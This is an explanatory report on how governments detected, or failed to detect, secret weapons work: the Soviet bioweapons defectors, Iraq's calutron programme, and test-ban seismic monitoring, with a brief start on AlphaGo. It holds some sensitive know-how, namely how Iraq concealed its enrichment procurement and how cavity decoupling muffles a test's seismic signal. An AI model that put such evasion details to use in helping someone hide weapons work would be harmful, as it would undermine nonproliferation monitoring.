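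Kanatjan Alibekov, now known as Ken Alibek, defected to the United States in the autumn of 1992. As a deputy director of Biopreparat and former head of a large production plant, he could describe the whole organization, whereas Pasechnik had run one institute. He also said that Compound 19 had produced anthrax on an industrial scale. In a joint statement that September, Russia had admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty and that some work had continued until March 1992. After Alibek defected, the British and Americans believed the programme was continuing firmly enough to challenge Russia about it again as late as 1993.

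### A lag of about 17 years

The programme lag was about 17 years, from the 1972 decision to Pasechnik's defection, or 15 to 16 years if counted from the founding of Biopreparat. The University of Maryland presentation gives 18 years, perhaps because it counts from the scientists' 1971 proposal.

The delay in detection could also be put at about eight years, since American agencies had judged by March 1980 that an illegal programme probably existed. But that judgement was about one military site, part of a system older than the treaty, and the United States did not recognize the programme's size until long afterwards. In 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency went further and accused the Soviet Union of using biotechnology to improve its weapons. Wampler and Blanton conclude that even the charges of the Reagan years understated the problem.

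### How far to trust the defectors

Both defectors had something to gain from being believed. Pasechnik worked for ten years at a British government microbiology centre and then founded a drug company, according to The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*. By 1998 Alibek was a programme manager at Battelle, an American research contractor, and was testifying to Congress about the threat. He published a memoir the next year. Both men's careers depended on knowledge that was more valuable if the danger was great, though this is not evidence that either of them lied.

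Their accounts were not fully independent. Alibek had helped handle the Soviet response to Pasechnik's revelations, so he had a good idea of what the West already knew. According to the University of Maryland presentation, he brought Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, the written reply to the protest, and Karpov told him that "none of what is written here is true".

Other evidence did confirm their main claims. A third defector came from Pasechnik's institute in 1992, and visits to Russian sites from 1992 to 1994 supported what the British and Americans believed. In 1995 Kazakhstan, by then independent, let an American team into the plant at Stepnogorsk that had taken over production after the Sverdlovsk accident. The Kremlin papers are stronger evidence, because officials wrote them for each other and had no reason to invent a violation. A later history of the programme draws on Central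 Committee papers and interviews with Soviet scientists and managers, according to CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland.

Some details are less well supported. Davis wrote in 1999 that the Soviet Union had intercontinental missiles with biological warheads ready before 1985, including the SS-18. According to the University of Maryland presentation, the SS-18 claim is absent from Alibek's debriefings, and American intelligence does not believe that such a weapon existed. Alibek may be a poor source on the missiles even if he was right about the institutes he ran, because another organization built the missiles.

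Pasechnik and Alibek had worked for Biopreparat, but the defence ministry controlled the weapons and any plans for using them. Russia promised in September 1992 to open the ministry's sites, but its negotiators then demanded that the two sides first agree on rules and definitions, and that Russia get access to American military laboratories overseas. The talks had collapsed by 1996, and outsiders still do not know whom the ministry meant to use the weapons against.

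## Iraq's electromagnetic uranium enrichment, 1982–1991

Iraq's secret uranium plants were much harder to disguise than the laboratories of the Soviet biological programme. They needed thousands of tonnes of iron, hundreds of tonnes of special copper and huge amounts of electricity, and Iraq bought much of the equipment from Western companies. Foreign governments also knew that Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb. Even so, they did not recognize how Iraq was enriching uranium until an engineer defected in 1991, months after American aircraft bombed the main plant.

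### How a calutron works

Ernest Lawrence of the University of California invented the calutron in the early 1940s. The machine vaporizes a uranium compound, turns the uranium atoms into ions (electrically charged atoms) and accelerates them into a vacuum chamber between the poles of a large magnet. The magnet bends their path into a circle:

radius = √(2 × mass × voltage ÷ charge) ÷ magnetic field

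All the ions have the same charge and cross the same voltage, so only their mass makes a difference. A uranium-235 ion is about 1.3 per cent lighter than a uranium-238 ion. Because of the square root, its circle is only about 0.6 per cent smaller. After half a turn, the gap between the two beams is twice the difference in radius. Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues (2008), in *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program*, work it out for a radius of one metre:

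gap = 100 cm × 3/238 ≈ 1.3 cm

Graphite pockets catch the two beams separately, but the beams spread and overlap, so a production machine enriches uranium to only 10 to 20 per cent. A second set of smaller machines must then enrich it to the roughly 90 per cent that weapons designers want.

Calutrons are also slow. A beam of one ampere delivers about 213 grams of uranium a day, of which only 1.5 grams is uranium-235. One such beam, running without a break, would take 45 years to collect 25 kilograms of uranium-235. At its peak in 1945, the American plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had more than 1,100 separating units and nearly 25,000 workers. Workers had to stop the machines regularly to take out the product and to recover the uranium, about 90 per cent of the total, that had missed the collecting pockets and stuck to the chamber walls.

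The Oak Ridge calutrons enriched the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, but the United States gave them up for weapons work after the war because gaseous diffusion runs continuously and costs less. It then declassified the technical details in steps between the late 1940s and the mid-1950s. According to Erkman and colleagues, people at the time believed that no country would ever use the method to make weapons material.

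### Why Iraq chose it

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq had bought from France. Iraq's leaders then approved a secret enrichment programme under Jafar Dhia Jaffar, a physicist who had trained in Britain. His scientists compared enrichment methods and ranked electromagnetic separation first. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997) gives their reasons. The open literature described the process well, and the main equipment was on no export control list. The machines are large and stationary, which suited inexperienced engineers better than fast-spinning centrifuges. Each machine also works independently, so one breakdown does not stop the others.

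Davis and Kay add that Iraq had plenty of cheap electricity, including hydroelectric capacity that stood idle much of the time. The cost and labour calutrons required were drawbacks for a commercial plant, but mattered much less to a government that wanted a few bombs. Davis and Kay estimate that Iraq spent $5–10 billion on its whole nuclear programme between 1981 and 1991.

A Yugoslav company began building the plant at Tarmiya in 1986, and the Iraqis used the same plans to build a duplicate at Ash Sharqat in the north. Tarmiya was far from full production when the Gulf War began in January 1991.

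| Tarmiya's large separators | Design | Achieved by January 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the main hall | 70 | 8 |
| Beam current from each ion source | 150 milliamps | often below 100 |
| Enrichment | 18% | 4% on average |
| Output | enough for 15–30 kg of highly enriched uranium a year | about 600 g of low-enriched uranium in total |

The design output is from Davis and Kay, and its upper end of 30 kilograms of uranium-235 a year looks too high. Albright calculates that 70 separators working to design, and collecting 55 per cent of the time, would have collected almost 12 kilograms a year from natural uranium. Even without stoppages, they would have collected little more than 20 kilograms. To reach 30, Iraq would have needed partly enriched uranium, and it failed to find a seller.

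The 600 grams that Tarmiya actually made contained about 24 grams of uranium-235, roughly a thousandth of what a first bomb needs.

### The signals

The magnets needed a grade of soft iron that Iraq could not make until June 1990. Six European companies sold Iraq more than 5,600 tonnes of soft iron, according to *EMIS Procurement*, a 2003 case study by the Institute for Science and International Security. Iraq ordered rough castings, chose specifications to avoid suspicion, and machined the castings into magnet poles at home. One foundry received an order for six pieces from an Iraqi state electrical company and, at about the same time, an order for 28 pieces from another European firm. Six of the 28 were identical to those the Iraqi company had ordered.

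A Finnish company supplied about 800 tonnes of hollow copper conductor for the magnet coils. These orders worried Iraqi officials because the product was so specialized, but the company seems never to have asked what it was for. Iraq needed almost 1,500 high-voltage power supplies but bought only about 40, from seven firms in four countries, and copied some of them to help meet the need. It told one American supplier that they were for radio-frequency heating and testing. Five of the six units in that order had the voltage stability that calutrons require. In 1989 suspicious American customs officers seized 27 large vacuum pumps bound for Iraq. Experts guessed that the pumps were for enrichment, but apparently nobody connected them with calutrons.

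Tarmiya had a 175-megawatt substation and about 130 one-megawatt transformers beside the main hall. The Iraqis buried the power lines to hide how much electricity the site used. They told the Yugoslav builders that the site was a factory for heavy military equipment, and kept them out of each building once it was finished.

Iraq had held some Western hostages near nuclear sites before releasing them in December 1990. An American official later said that particles removed from the hostages gave evidence of calutron activity. A calutron produces very depleted uranium as well as enriched uranium, so very depleted particles would be a strong clue. Officials would not say whether any of these particles were that depleted, and they did not consider the evidence conclusive until they had more direct information.

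Most of these signals had an innocent explanation. Iron, copper and power supplies have many uses, and a factory for military equipment could need a lot of electricity. Together, the signals were harder to explain innocently, but the evidence was scattered among companies, customs officers and intelligence agencies in several countries. Davis and Kay leave open whether the quantities alone should have made intelligence agencies suspicious.

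### Why analysts looked for centrifuges

American analysts had discounted calutrons as slow and inefficient, and most experts expected Iraq to use centrifuges, according to the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991). This was partly mirror-imaging, since a modern Western enrichment company would choose centrifuges. Analysts also misjudged how much the old method could be improved. The Iraqis had added computer controls and better magnets, although the machines still broke down constantly.

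A 1982 report from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory had given the experts a hint by suggesting that calutrons might attract a country with plenty of money, spare electricity and a large labour force. The report listed 20 countries that had done research on calutrons, but Iraq was not among them.

The assumption about centrifuges was especially hard to correct because it was half right. Iraq did have a centrifuge programme, with help from German experts, and it was buying special steel and carbon fibre that governments were supposed to control. Analysts who looked for centrifuges therefore found good evidence of them. That evidence did not rule out a second enrichment method, but it gave analysts an explanation for Iraq's suspicious behaviour, so they had less reason to look for another.

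The IAEA's inspectors were no better placed to detect the programme. Twice a year they visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, where Iraq built and ran its first calutrons. But they checked only declared nuclear material, in areas that made up little more than a quarter of the site, according to Thorne's *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992). The agency could ask for a special inspection elsewhere but never had, and Davis and Kay found no record that any government had suggested one in Iraq. They add that the US tilt towards Iraq during the Iran–Iraq War may have made concealment easier.

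Analysts estimated when Iraq could build a bomb better than they identified how it was enriching uranium. In 1990 they said that a crash programme might give Iraq one crude device within a year, but that regular production was 5 to 10 years away. Iraq had ordered a crash programme that August, using reactor fuel under IAEA inspection. Albright thinks it could have finished a device in the second half of 1991 if it had solved the remaining technical problems. On his figures, Tarmiya, the main enrichment plant, would probably not have made enough material for a bomb from natural uranium until 1994 or 1995, close to the early end of the analysts' range. Their forecast of the date seems reasonable, even though they did not know about the plant.

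### Discovery in 1991

Early in the war, an American aircraft diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building at Tarmiya. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people removing equipment. This convinced the Americans that the site was important, and they destroyed it and the identical buildings at Ash Sharqat in heavy raids without knowing what the buildings were for.

After the war, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its nuclear weapons materials and facilities and to admit inspectors. On 18 April Iraq said it had no material usable in weapons. The first inspection team arrived on 14 May, looking for a suspected centrifuge programme. At Tarmiya the inspectors found no sign of centrifuges, but they noticed an enormous electricity supply and rows of identical electrical cabinets, which did not fit Iraq's claim that the site made transformers.

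While the team was in Iraq, an electrical engineer fled the country and told American officials that he had worked on a huge electromagnetic separation project. Veterans of the wartime American calutron programme then examined the team's photographs of Tarmiya. Reconnaissance pictures also showed Iraqis digging up large discs they had buried near Tuwaitha. The discs turned out to be parts of the magnets.

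A second team, led by David Kay, searched for the discs. On 23 June Iraqi soldiers refused to let it into a military camp at Abu Gharaib, and when they opened the gates three days later the camp was empty. Every earlier inspection had come with at least six hours' notice, but on 28 June the team arrived unannounced at another military compound, at Fallujah. Guards again refused to let the inspectors search it but allowed some of them to climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Other inspectors drove 30 kilometres round the compound, caught up with the convoy and photographed the magnet parts. Iraqi security men fired at them and searched them, but they kept the film.

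Iraq declared its electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical enrichment work on 7 July, 54 days after the first team arrived. Davis and Kay date the admission to May, but Thorne's day-by-day chronology and Davis and Kay's own account of events after Fallujah both point to July. The declaration also included nearly 400 tonnes of previously unreported uranium.

Even then, Iraq denied that it had been designing a weapon. In September inspectors seized documents in Baghdad that proved it had. The crash programme remained secret through four years of unusually intrusive inspection, until Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and a former head of the weapons programmes, defected in August 1995.

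American estimates had gone from too low to too high. In the summer of 1991, press reports claimed that Iraq had secretly made 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and a leaked intelligence estimate put the figure at about 12. UN inspectors thought Iraq had made 3 kilograms at most. According to the Iraqi figures that Albright gives, the calutrons had made 7.3 grams of uranium enriched above 20 per cent.

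### Did Western governments already know?

André Gsponer, a physicist who worked at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, argues that the signs were visible much earlier and that Western governments partly feigned their surprise. Gsponer, Erkman and colleagues write that an Iraqi engineer came to CERN in spring 1979 to ask about the construction of an unusual large magnet. The engineer said that Jaffar, who had worked at CERN in the 1970s, had sent him. He claimed to be interested in storing energy, but that would have required a superconducting magnet, and the one he asked about was not superconducting. Gsponer concluded that Iraq wanted to build calutrons.

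He was probably right about Iraq's interest. Khidhir Hamza, a senior Iraqi nuclear scientist, said in 1999 that the programme had collected magnet-design software from CERN in the 1970s. Albright, citing Hamza and Iraqi documents, also reports that related work began that decade. But the visit was a weaker clue than it now seems. Jack Steinberger, a Nobel laureate at CERN, wrote that the magnet's basic design was of no conceivable interest for calutrons, and Iraq eventually chose a different one. CERN's director pointed out that the engineer had received only public information.

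Gsponer did little to make the warning public. A 1995 newspaper article in the same collection says that he named Iraq in a paper for a 1980 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By his own account, he cut that passage before sending the paper out, so only a few reviewers saw it. He feared for his own safety and that of his former colleagues, since saboteurs and assassins had recently attacked people and companies helping Iraq. Journals then rejected the shortened version. He suspects censorship, but the physicist Robert Mozley, who had also written on enrichment, told him that publishers are reluctant to accept new ideas from people who are not famous.

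Gsponer has no document showing that a government knew about the calutrons. He argues mainly that such a large programme could not have escaped notice, and that the United States may have let it grow to justify military action. American conduct in 1991 is hard to reconcile with this. President George Bush had named Iraq's nuclear potential as a target on the first night of the war, yet a diverted aircraft made the first strike on Tarmiya. If the Americans had known what the plant was, they would hardly have left attacking it to chance.

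A more modest version of the charge is better supported. Intelligence agencies missed the calutrons, but they knew Iraq wanted to build a bomb. Albright wrote in 1993 that Western governments had not aggressively pursued leads about Iraq's nuclear work in the 1980s, and that intelligence agencies knew enough before the invasion of Kuwait to justify some kind of intervention.

### What inspectors changed

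After 1991 the IAEA began looking for undeclared activities as well as checking declared material. It became willing to use intelligence from governments, and in the mid-1990s it made environmental sampling routine. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories measure the isotopes in the dust, sometimes in a single particle. Iraq first separated uranium at Tuwaitha in January 1986, so sampling the right buildings there would have had a good chance of exposing the programme five years earlier.

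The inspectors also needed the right to enter those buildings. In May 1997 the agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, an agreement that countries can add to their existing inspection arrangements. A country that accepts it must declare much more, including the manufacture of electromagnetic separators, even if no uranium is present. It must also let inspectors into any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice but sometimes with two hours'. But the protocol is voluntary, and inspectors still need some reason to visit a secret plant far from any declared site.

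### The aluminium tubes

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. When Albright revised his study in October 2002, he wrote that their absence raised "deep concern" that Iraq was making steady progress towards nuclear weapons. He based this partly on the size of the programme before 1991. He added that no evidence had emerged that Iraq had bought bomb material abroad.

The mistaken National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons appeared that month. Its main evidence for a revived nuclear programme was Iraq's attempts to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, which most American intelligence agencies believed were for centrifuge rotors. Enrichment experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely meant for artillery rockets. The tubes matched the dimensions of a rocket Iraq already made.

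The memory of 1991 made the nuclear explanation more believable. Iraq had bought hundreds of tonnes of aluminium tube for its centrifuge programme in the 1980s, though for casings and pumps. Its more advanced rotors were made of special steel and carbon fibre, so aluminium ones would have been a step backwards. That would normally count strongly against the centrifuge theory, but Iraq had already surprised analysts once by choosing an outdated method. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the errors of 1991 had shaken analysts and left them determined not to underestimate Iraq again.

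Analysts had accepted innocent explanations for Iraq's purchases too readily in the 1980s. By 2002 they had learned to expect concealment, and most were too reluctant to accept such explanations. As in the 1980s, they were looking for centrifuges and found what looked like evidence of them.

The inspectors returned in November 2002 with their new methods. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme or that the tubes were for anything but rockets. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. Their own investigators eventually reached the same conclusion about the tubes.

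## Global test monitoring and the nuclear tests of 1998–2017

Unlike a hidden enrichment plant, a nuclear explosion shakes the ground for thousands of kilometres, so governments can watch for one everywhere at once. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, bans all nuclear explosions and relies on a network of sensors and analysts that operates continuously, whether or not anyone expects a test. The treaty is still not in force because nine countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States, Russia, China, India and North Korea, have not ratified it. Its organization in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs the network provisionally.

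### From the station to the bulletin

The network had 293 certified stations out of a planned 321 at the end of 2025, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Fourteen certified laboratories bring the total to 307 facilities.

| Stations | Certified | Planned | What they pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 45 | 50 | Waves in the ground |
| Auxiliary seismic | 110 | 120 | The same, to help locate and identify events |
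| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | Sound in the ocean |
| Infrasound | 54 | 60 | Sound in the air too low for people to hear |
| Radionuclide | 73 | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, xenon gas |

The stations send about 36 gigabytes of data and analysis a day through satellite, mobile and internet links. In Vienna, computers look for signals at different stations that could have come from the same event, and list the possible events. Analysts correct this list and issue it as the Reviewed Event Bulletin. In 2025 a working group of member states agreed that analysts should start from a list made by NET-VISA, a program based on Bayesian statistics. The CTBTO passes the data and bulletins to governments, which decide for themselves whether somebody has tested a bomb.

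Seismologists work out the distance to an explosion from the time between the arrivals of two kinds of wave. P waves squeeze the rock, while S waves shear it sideways and travel about half as fast. If P waves travel at 8 kilometres a second, each second between the two arrivals adds about 8 kilometres to the distance. Seismologists combine the distances from several stations to find the location.

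The plan for such a network is much older than the treaty. In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight Western and Soviet-bloc countries met in Geneva to work out how to police a test ban, and proposed 160 to 170 land stations. They had good records of only one fully underground explosion, the American Rainier test of 1957. Early attempts to relate yield to seismic signal were crude. One rule, if extended to 100 kilotons, implied that all of a bomb's energy would become seismic waves, but the true share is below 1 per cent.

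The American government then funded decades of research through the programme that produced the Vela satellites, and equipped about 120 stations worldwide with standard seismometers. From 1976, an international group of experts designed and rehearsed the exchange of data. A prototype of the present network began operating in January 1995, 20 months before the treaty opened for signature.

### From magnitude to yield

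Seismologists put explosions on the same kind of magnitude scale as earthquakes, where one unit means a tenfold difference in the size of the waves. For a bomb packed tightly into hard rock, a standard formula is

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a 1-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 4.45. Turned round, the formula gives the yield:

yield = 10^((magnitude − 4.45) ÷ 0.75)

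An error of 0.1 in the magnitude therefore changes the estimated yield by 36 per cent.

The constants relating magnitude to yield depend on the rock. A study of the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, found 4.48 and 0.79. For explosions in salt, *Underground nuclear explosions at Azgir, Kazakhstan* gives 4.425 and 0.832. The three formulas agree closely at 1 kiloton, but for a magnitude of 6.0 they give 117, 84 and 78 kilotons respectively.

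The relation between magnitude and yield differs much more in other regions. *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty* (van der Vink, Park and colleagues, 1998), an account of the network's early performance, equates 1 kiloton with a magnitude of about 4. The hard-rock formula would convert that magnitude to a quarter of a kiloton. The rock under Nevada absorbs more of the seismic waves than the rock under Kazakhstan. In the 1980s American officials accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding an agreed limit of 150 kilotons, partly because they had not allowed enough for this difference.

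A country could also muffle a test's seismic signal by exploding the bomb in a large cavity, where the gas pushes on the walls too gently to crush them. *Enhanced Coupling and Decoupling of Underground Nuclear Explosions* calculates that in granite, nearly full muffling of a 1-kiloton bomb takes a cavity 20 metres in radius. Miners would have to remove about 33,500 cubic metres (90,000 tonnes) of rock without attracting attention. A small chamber would make the signal stronger than if there were no chamber, with the strongest signal at a radius of about 2 metres.

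In 1966 the United States exploded a small bomb in a salt cavity in Mississippi, and the seismic waves were about 70 times smaller than they would have been without the cavity. If a cavity muffles a 1-kiloton test that well, then

magnitude = 4.45 − log₁₀(70) ≈ 4.45 − 1.85 = 2.6

(The factor of 70 applies to the waves; dividing the yield by it would give a magnitude of 3.1.) Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so analysts looking for the muffled test would have to sort through about 70 times as many natural events. According to *Calibration of Local Magnitude Scales for Use in Seismic Monitoring*, a 1995 technical report, policing muffled tests would mean routinely identifying many events between magnitudes 2.0 and 3.5.

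### North Korea's six tests

North Korea tested six bombs between 2006 and 2017, and the network recorded all of them. The yields in the table are estimates by Yao and colleagues, as listed in *North Korea Nuclear Tests*.

| Test | Yield (kilotons) | First location sent or published | Xenon confirming a nuclear source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 0.5 | Within 2 hours | After two weeks |
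| 25 May 2009 | 8 | After about 90 minutes | None |
| 12 February 2013 | 14 | Before North Korea's announcement | After more than four weeks |
| 6 January 2016 | 11 | Same day | No confirmation reported |
| 9 September 2016 | 18 | Same day | No confirmation reported |
| 3 September 2017 | 109 | Same day | No confirmation reported |

In 2006, when the network was just over half built, more than twenty of its seismic stations recorded the explosion. Governments had an automatic analysis in less than two hours and a reviewed one two days later, according to CTBTO. For the 2009 test, Scoop's *Analysis Of The Announced DPRK Nuclear Test* puts the first message to governments at 02:24 GMT. In 2013, 94 seismic stations recorded the test. The area in which analysts placed the explosion shrank from 880 square kilometres in 2006 to 265 in 2009 and 181 in 2013, according to CTBTO (2013).

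Seismic waves can show that an explosion took place but not that it was nuclear. To confirm that, the monitoring network must detect radioactive particles or xenon that has leaked from the test tunnel. After North Korea's 2006 test, a station 7,500 kilometres away at Yellowknife, Canada, detected xenon-133. By 2009 the network had grown from 10 xenon detectors to 22, some of them close to North Korea. Scoop's *Initial Findings On The DPRK's Announced Test* suggested that confirmation would probably come sooner than in 2006, but it never came. By one estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's 2009 Nuclear Test*, the tunnel contained more than 99.9 per cent of the radioactivity. In 2013, stations in Japan and Russia had found no xenon a month after the test but eventually detected some, CTBTO reports.

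The Congressional Research Service also considered whether North Korea had faked the 2009 test with ordinary explosives. Faking the small 2006 test would have taken about 500 tonnes of explosives, the 2009 test nearly 8,000, and the 2017 test more than 100,000, so hardly anyone doubts that the later tests were nuclear, even without radioactive xenon as evidence. North Korea also announced its tests and used the same mountain for the last five. A single small explosion at an unfamiliar site would be much harder to judge if the country that owned the site denied it.

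The tests' yields are less certain than their locations. CTBTO put the magnitude of North Korea's September 2017 test at 5.8 in its statement that day, and later revised it to 6.1 (CTBTO, *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test*). With the hard-rock formula, that revision raises the estimated yield from 63 kilotons to 158.

### India's tests of May 1998

On 11 May 1998 India announced that it had set off three nuclear devices at once at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. Only 61 per cent of the planned seismic stations were working, according to Physics World. The prototype data centre still had recordings from 62 stations, and van der Vink and colleagues found that the waves had unmistakably come from an explosion.

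The recordings also cast doubt on India's claims about the size of the tests. India said the three devices totalled 55 kilotons, which by the hard-rock formula should have produced a magnitude of about 5.8. The measured magnitude was 5.2, which gives 10 kilotons. Van der Vink and colleagues estimated 12, with a range of 5 to 25. Indian scientists, in the BARC Newsletter (1998), used slower waves that travel along the Earth's surface and got 58 kilotons. But the American measurements they cite range from 3.4 to 3.8 on the surface-wave scale, which by their own formula gives about 32 to 95 kilotons. A comparison with India's 1974 test in the same desert is more useful, because the rock affects both signals in a similar way. It suggests that the 1998 explosion was about twice as large as the earlier one, for which India had announced 12 kilotons at most.

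India announced two more tests on 13 May, with a total yield of 0.8 kilotons (800 tonnes), but no station recorded them. The most likely explanation is that the explosions were much smaller than India said. A seismic station at Nilore in Pakistan, 750 kilometres away, should have detected an explosion of 10 tonnes, or of 100 tonnes if ground conditions made detection harder. A dozen specialists consulted by Science thought that the network should easily have detected tests of the size India claimed. Critics of the treaty, however, took the lack of a signal as proof that countries could cheat.

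American intelligence gave no warning of India's nuclear tests in 1998. In late 1995 it had spotted test preparations at Pokhran, and India held off after diplomats protested. Best (1998) notes in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* that the protest may have taught the Indians what the Americans could see. In 1998 crews worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its usual place by dawn. According to Clark (2021), they hid the shafts under camouflage netting and disguised their radio traffic with code words, including "White House".

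George Tenet, the CIA's director, asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to review the failure to foresee India's 1998 tests. India's new governing party, the BJP, had promised in its manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". Jeremiah found that intelligence officers and policymakers had expected the party to drop this promise, as Western politicians often do. They had also doubted that India would risk its economy by testing, but the Indians saw the matter differently. This was mirror-imaging again, and Indian officials encouraged it by telling American visitors that they planned a long policy review first.

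Jeremiah also found too few analysts for the number of photographs. One analyst regularly covered the test site. After the tests, a team of ten spent five days on the same material and could piece together signs of preparation, but they knew what to look for, and there had been similar activity at Pokhran for years. He recommended that the agencies

- bring in outside experts who would challenge the prevailing view
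- hire and train more people to read the imagery they already collected
- direct satellites, intercepts and agents as one system
- make it clear who was responsible for what.

Jeremiah attributed the surprise to American failure and Indian success in "about equal" measure. He doubted that a warning would have stopped the tests.

### The disputed event of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American undersecretary of state, accused China of having secretly tested a nuclear device on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its test site in Xinjiang. CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, replied that its monitoring network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that on 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave a time of 9:18 GMT and a magnitude of 2.75. The same day, CTBTO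 (2026) said that it had recorded "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" at that time. The network can identify tests of about 500 tonnes or more. These events were far smaller, so the data alone could not show what had caused them. This is compatible with Floyd's statement, because the network can record signals that are too weak to identify.

A magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tonnes in the hard-rock formula, or about 20 tonnes when scaled from van der Vink and colleagues' figure of 10 tonnes for magnitude 2.5. Both numbers are rough because seismologists derived the formula mostly from much larger explosions. Yeaw suggested that China had muffled the explosion in an underground chamber, according to Samaa TV. If the chamber muffled it by the full factor of 70, a bomb of about 1.6 kilotons could have produced the same signal. The small signal is consistent with muffling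 but is not evidence of it.

The location also counts against the accusation, though less than it seems to, because a weak signal gives an imprecise location. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese research institute JIIA, puts CTBTO's coordinates well over 100 kilometres from the test site. Those coordinates also place the two events about 60 kilometres apart. The seismologist Ben Dando told NPR (2026) that only one station had recorded the signal and that it could still have come from a natural event. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no earthquake at the site in public databases, but these could easily miss an event this small.

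Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, lists three possibilities: a test too small for the network to detect, a test that the data centre missed, or no test. China denies the accusation. The public evidence does not prove it, though the United States may have secret evidence. Inspectors could look for traces on the ground, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force.

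### What the network depends on

India could hide its trucks and shafts from satellites, but seismometers abroad would still detect a large bomb exploding in rock. The global monitoring network works because physicists know how a nuclear explosion affects its surroundings, whoever built the bomb. Seismologists could also study the records of about 2,000 earlier tests. Seismometers can detect a test only once the bomb explodes, so better ones could not have given Washington the advance warning it lacked in 1998.

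Calibration takes many years. Russia released the yields of many Soviet tests only in the early 1990s, and *Magnitude-yield relation for Soviet Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* (Peacock, 2026) still uses Soviet explosions to refine the formula relating magnitude to yield. Xenon detection is complicated by a changing background of xenon from other sources. CTBTO has been studying that background since 2008 and had three mobile detectors in Japan for this work in 2025.

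The network also needs money in years when nobody tests. CTBTO's 2025 budget was about $139 million at its official exchange rate, and member states froze it at that level for 2026, a cut after inflation. By the end of 2025 they had paid about 84 per cent of that year's dues, compared with about 95 per cent a year earlier. Much of the equipment is old, and technicians worked on 62 replacement projects in 2025. Host countries are supposed to maintain the auxiliary seismic stations, but many poorer ones struggle to, and stations in Indonesia and Kazakhstan resumed work in 2025 only after outside help. Other uses of the network, such as tsunami warning, for which 22 countries have agreements with CTBTO, give governments a reason to keep paying. Even successful monitoring programmes can come close to losing their funding, as the American air-sampling programme did in 1949.

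A false alarm in 1997 shows the value of sharing data. On 16 August, American analysts saw activity that looked like preparations for a nuclear test at the Russian test site on Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic island. The same day, seismometers recorded an event of magnitude 3.5. A station in southern Finland was about as far from the event as from the test site, so the time between the arrival of the P and S waves there was consistent with a test. The United States formally accused Russia of a probable nuclear explosion, but the event was an earthquake under the sea, more than 130 kilometres from the site.

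Van der Vink and colleagues blame the mistake on analysts who used only stations in the American monitoring system. Openly available records from another Finnish station, at Kevo, put the event at least 80 kilometres from the test site and showed S waves too strong for an explosion. The prototype data centre, which used more stations than the Americans did, placed the event offshore within hours.

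Governments can also withhold data. American officials have accused China of blocking the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*. Only nearby stations record small events, so losing one station's data can make it impossible to identify the cause. The loss matters much less for large events. The station at Nilore stopped transmitting two hours before Pakistan's first nuclear test on 28 May 1998, but 65 other stations recorded the explosion.

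## AlphaGo and ChatGPT: surprises in public view

Governments could learn about AlphaGo and ChatGPT without sensors, because the companies that built these AI programs announced them. AlphaGo came from DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, and in March 2016 it beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, which answers questions in ordinary conversation, on 30 November 2022. It gained 100 million users in two months, according to the newsletter The Option Space. Governments responded to both programs with new funding or rules, although researchers had already published much of the underlying work.

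### What experts expected of Go

A computer had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, but Go has far more possible games. *AlphaGo의 인공지능* (김, 안 and 추, 2016), a paper for South Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute, gives figures of roughly 35⁸⁰ (about 10¹²⁴) for chess and 250¹⁵⁰ (about 10³⁶⁰) for Go. The best Go programs before AlphaGo played like strong amateurs. In 2012 one of them, Zen, beat a leading professional with a four-stone head start. Two years later Rémi Coulom, who wrote a rival program, guessed that a computer might need another ten years to win without a head start.

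In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. DeepMind had first trained a neural network on about 29 million positions from games between people, until it could predict the human player's next move 57 per cent of the time. The network then played against versions of itself and adjusted to favour moves that led to wins. A second network estimated which side was winning. AlphaGo used both to decide which sequences of moves to explore, so it didn't have to search them all.

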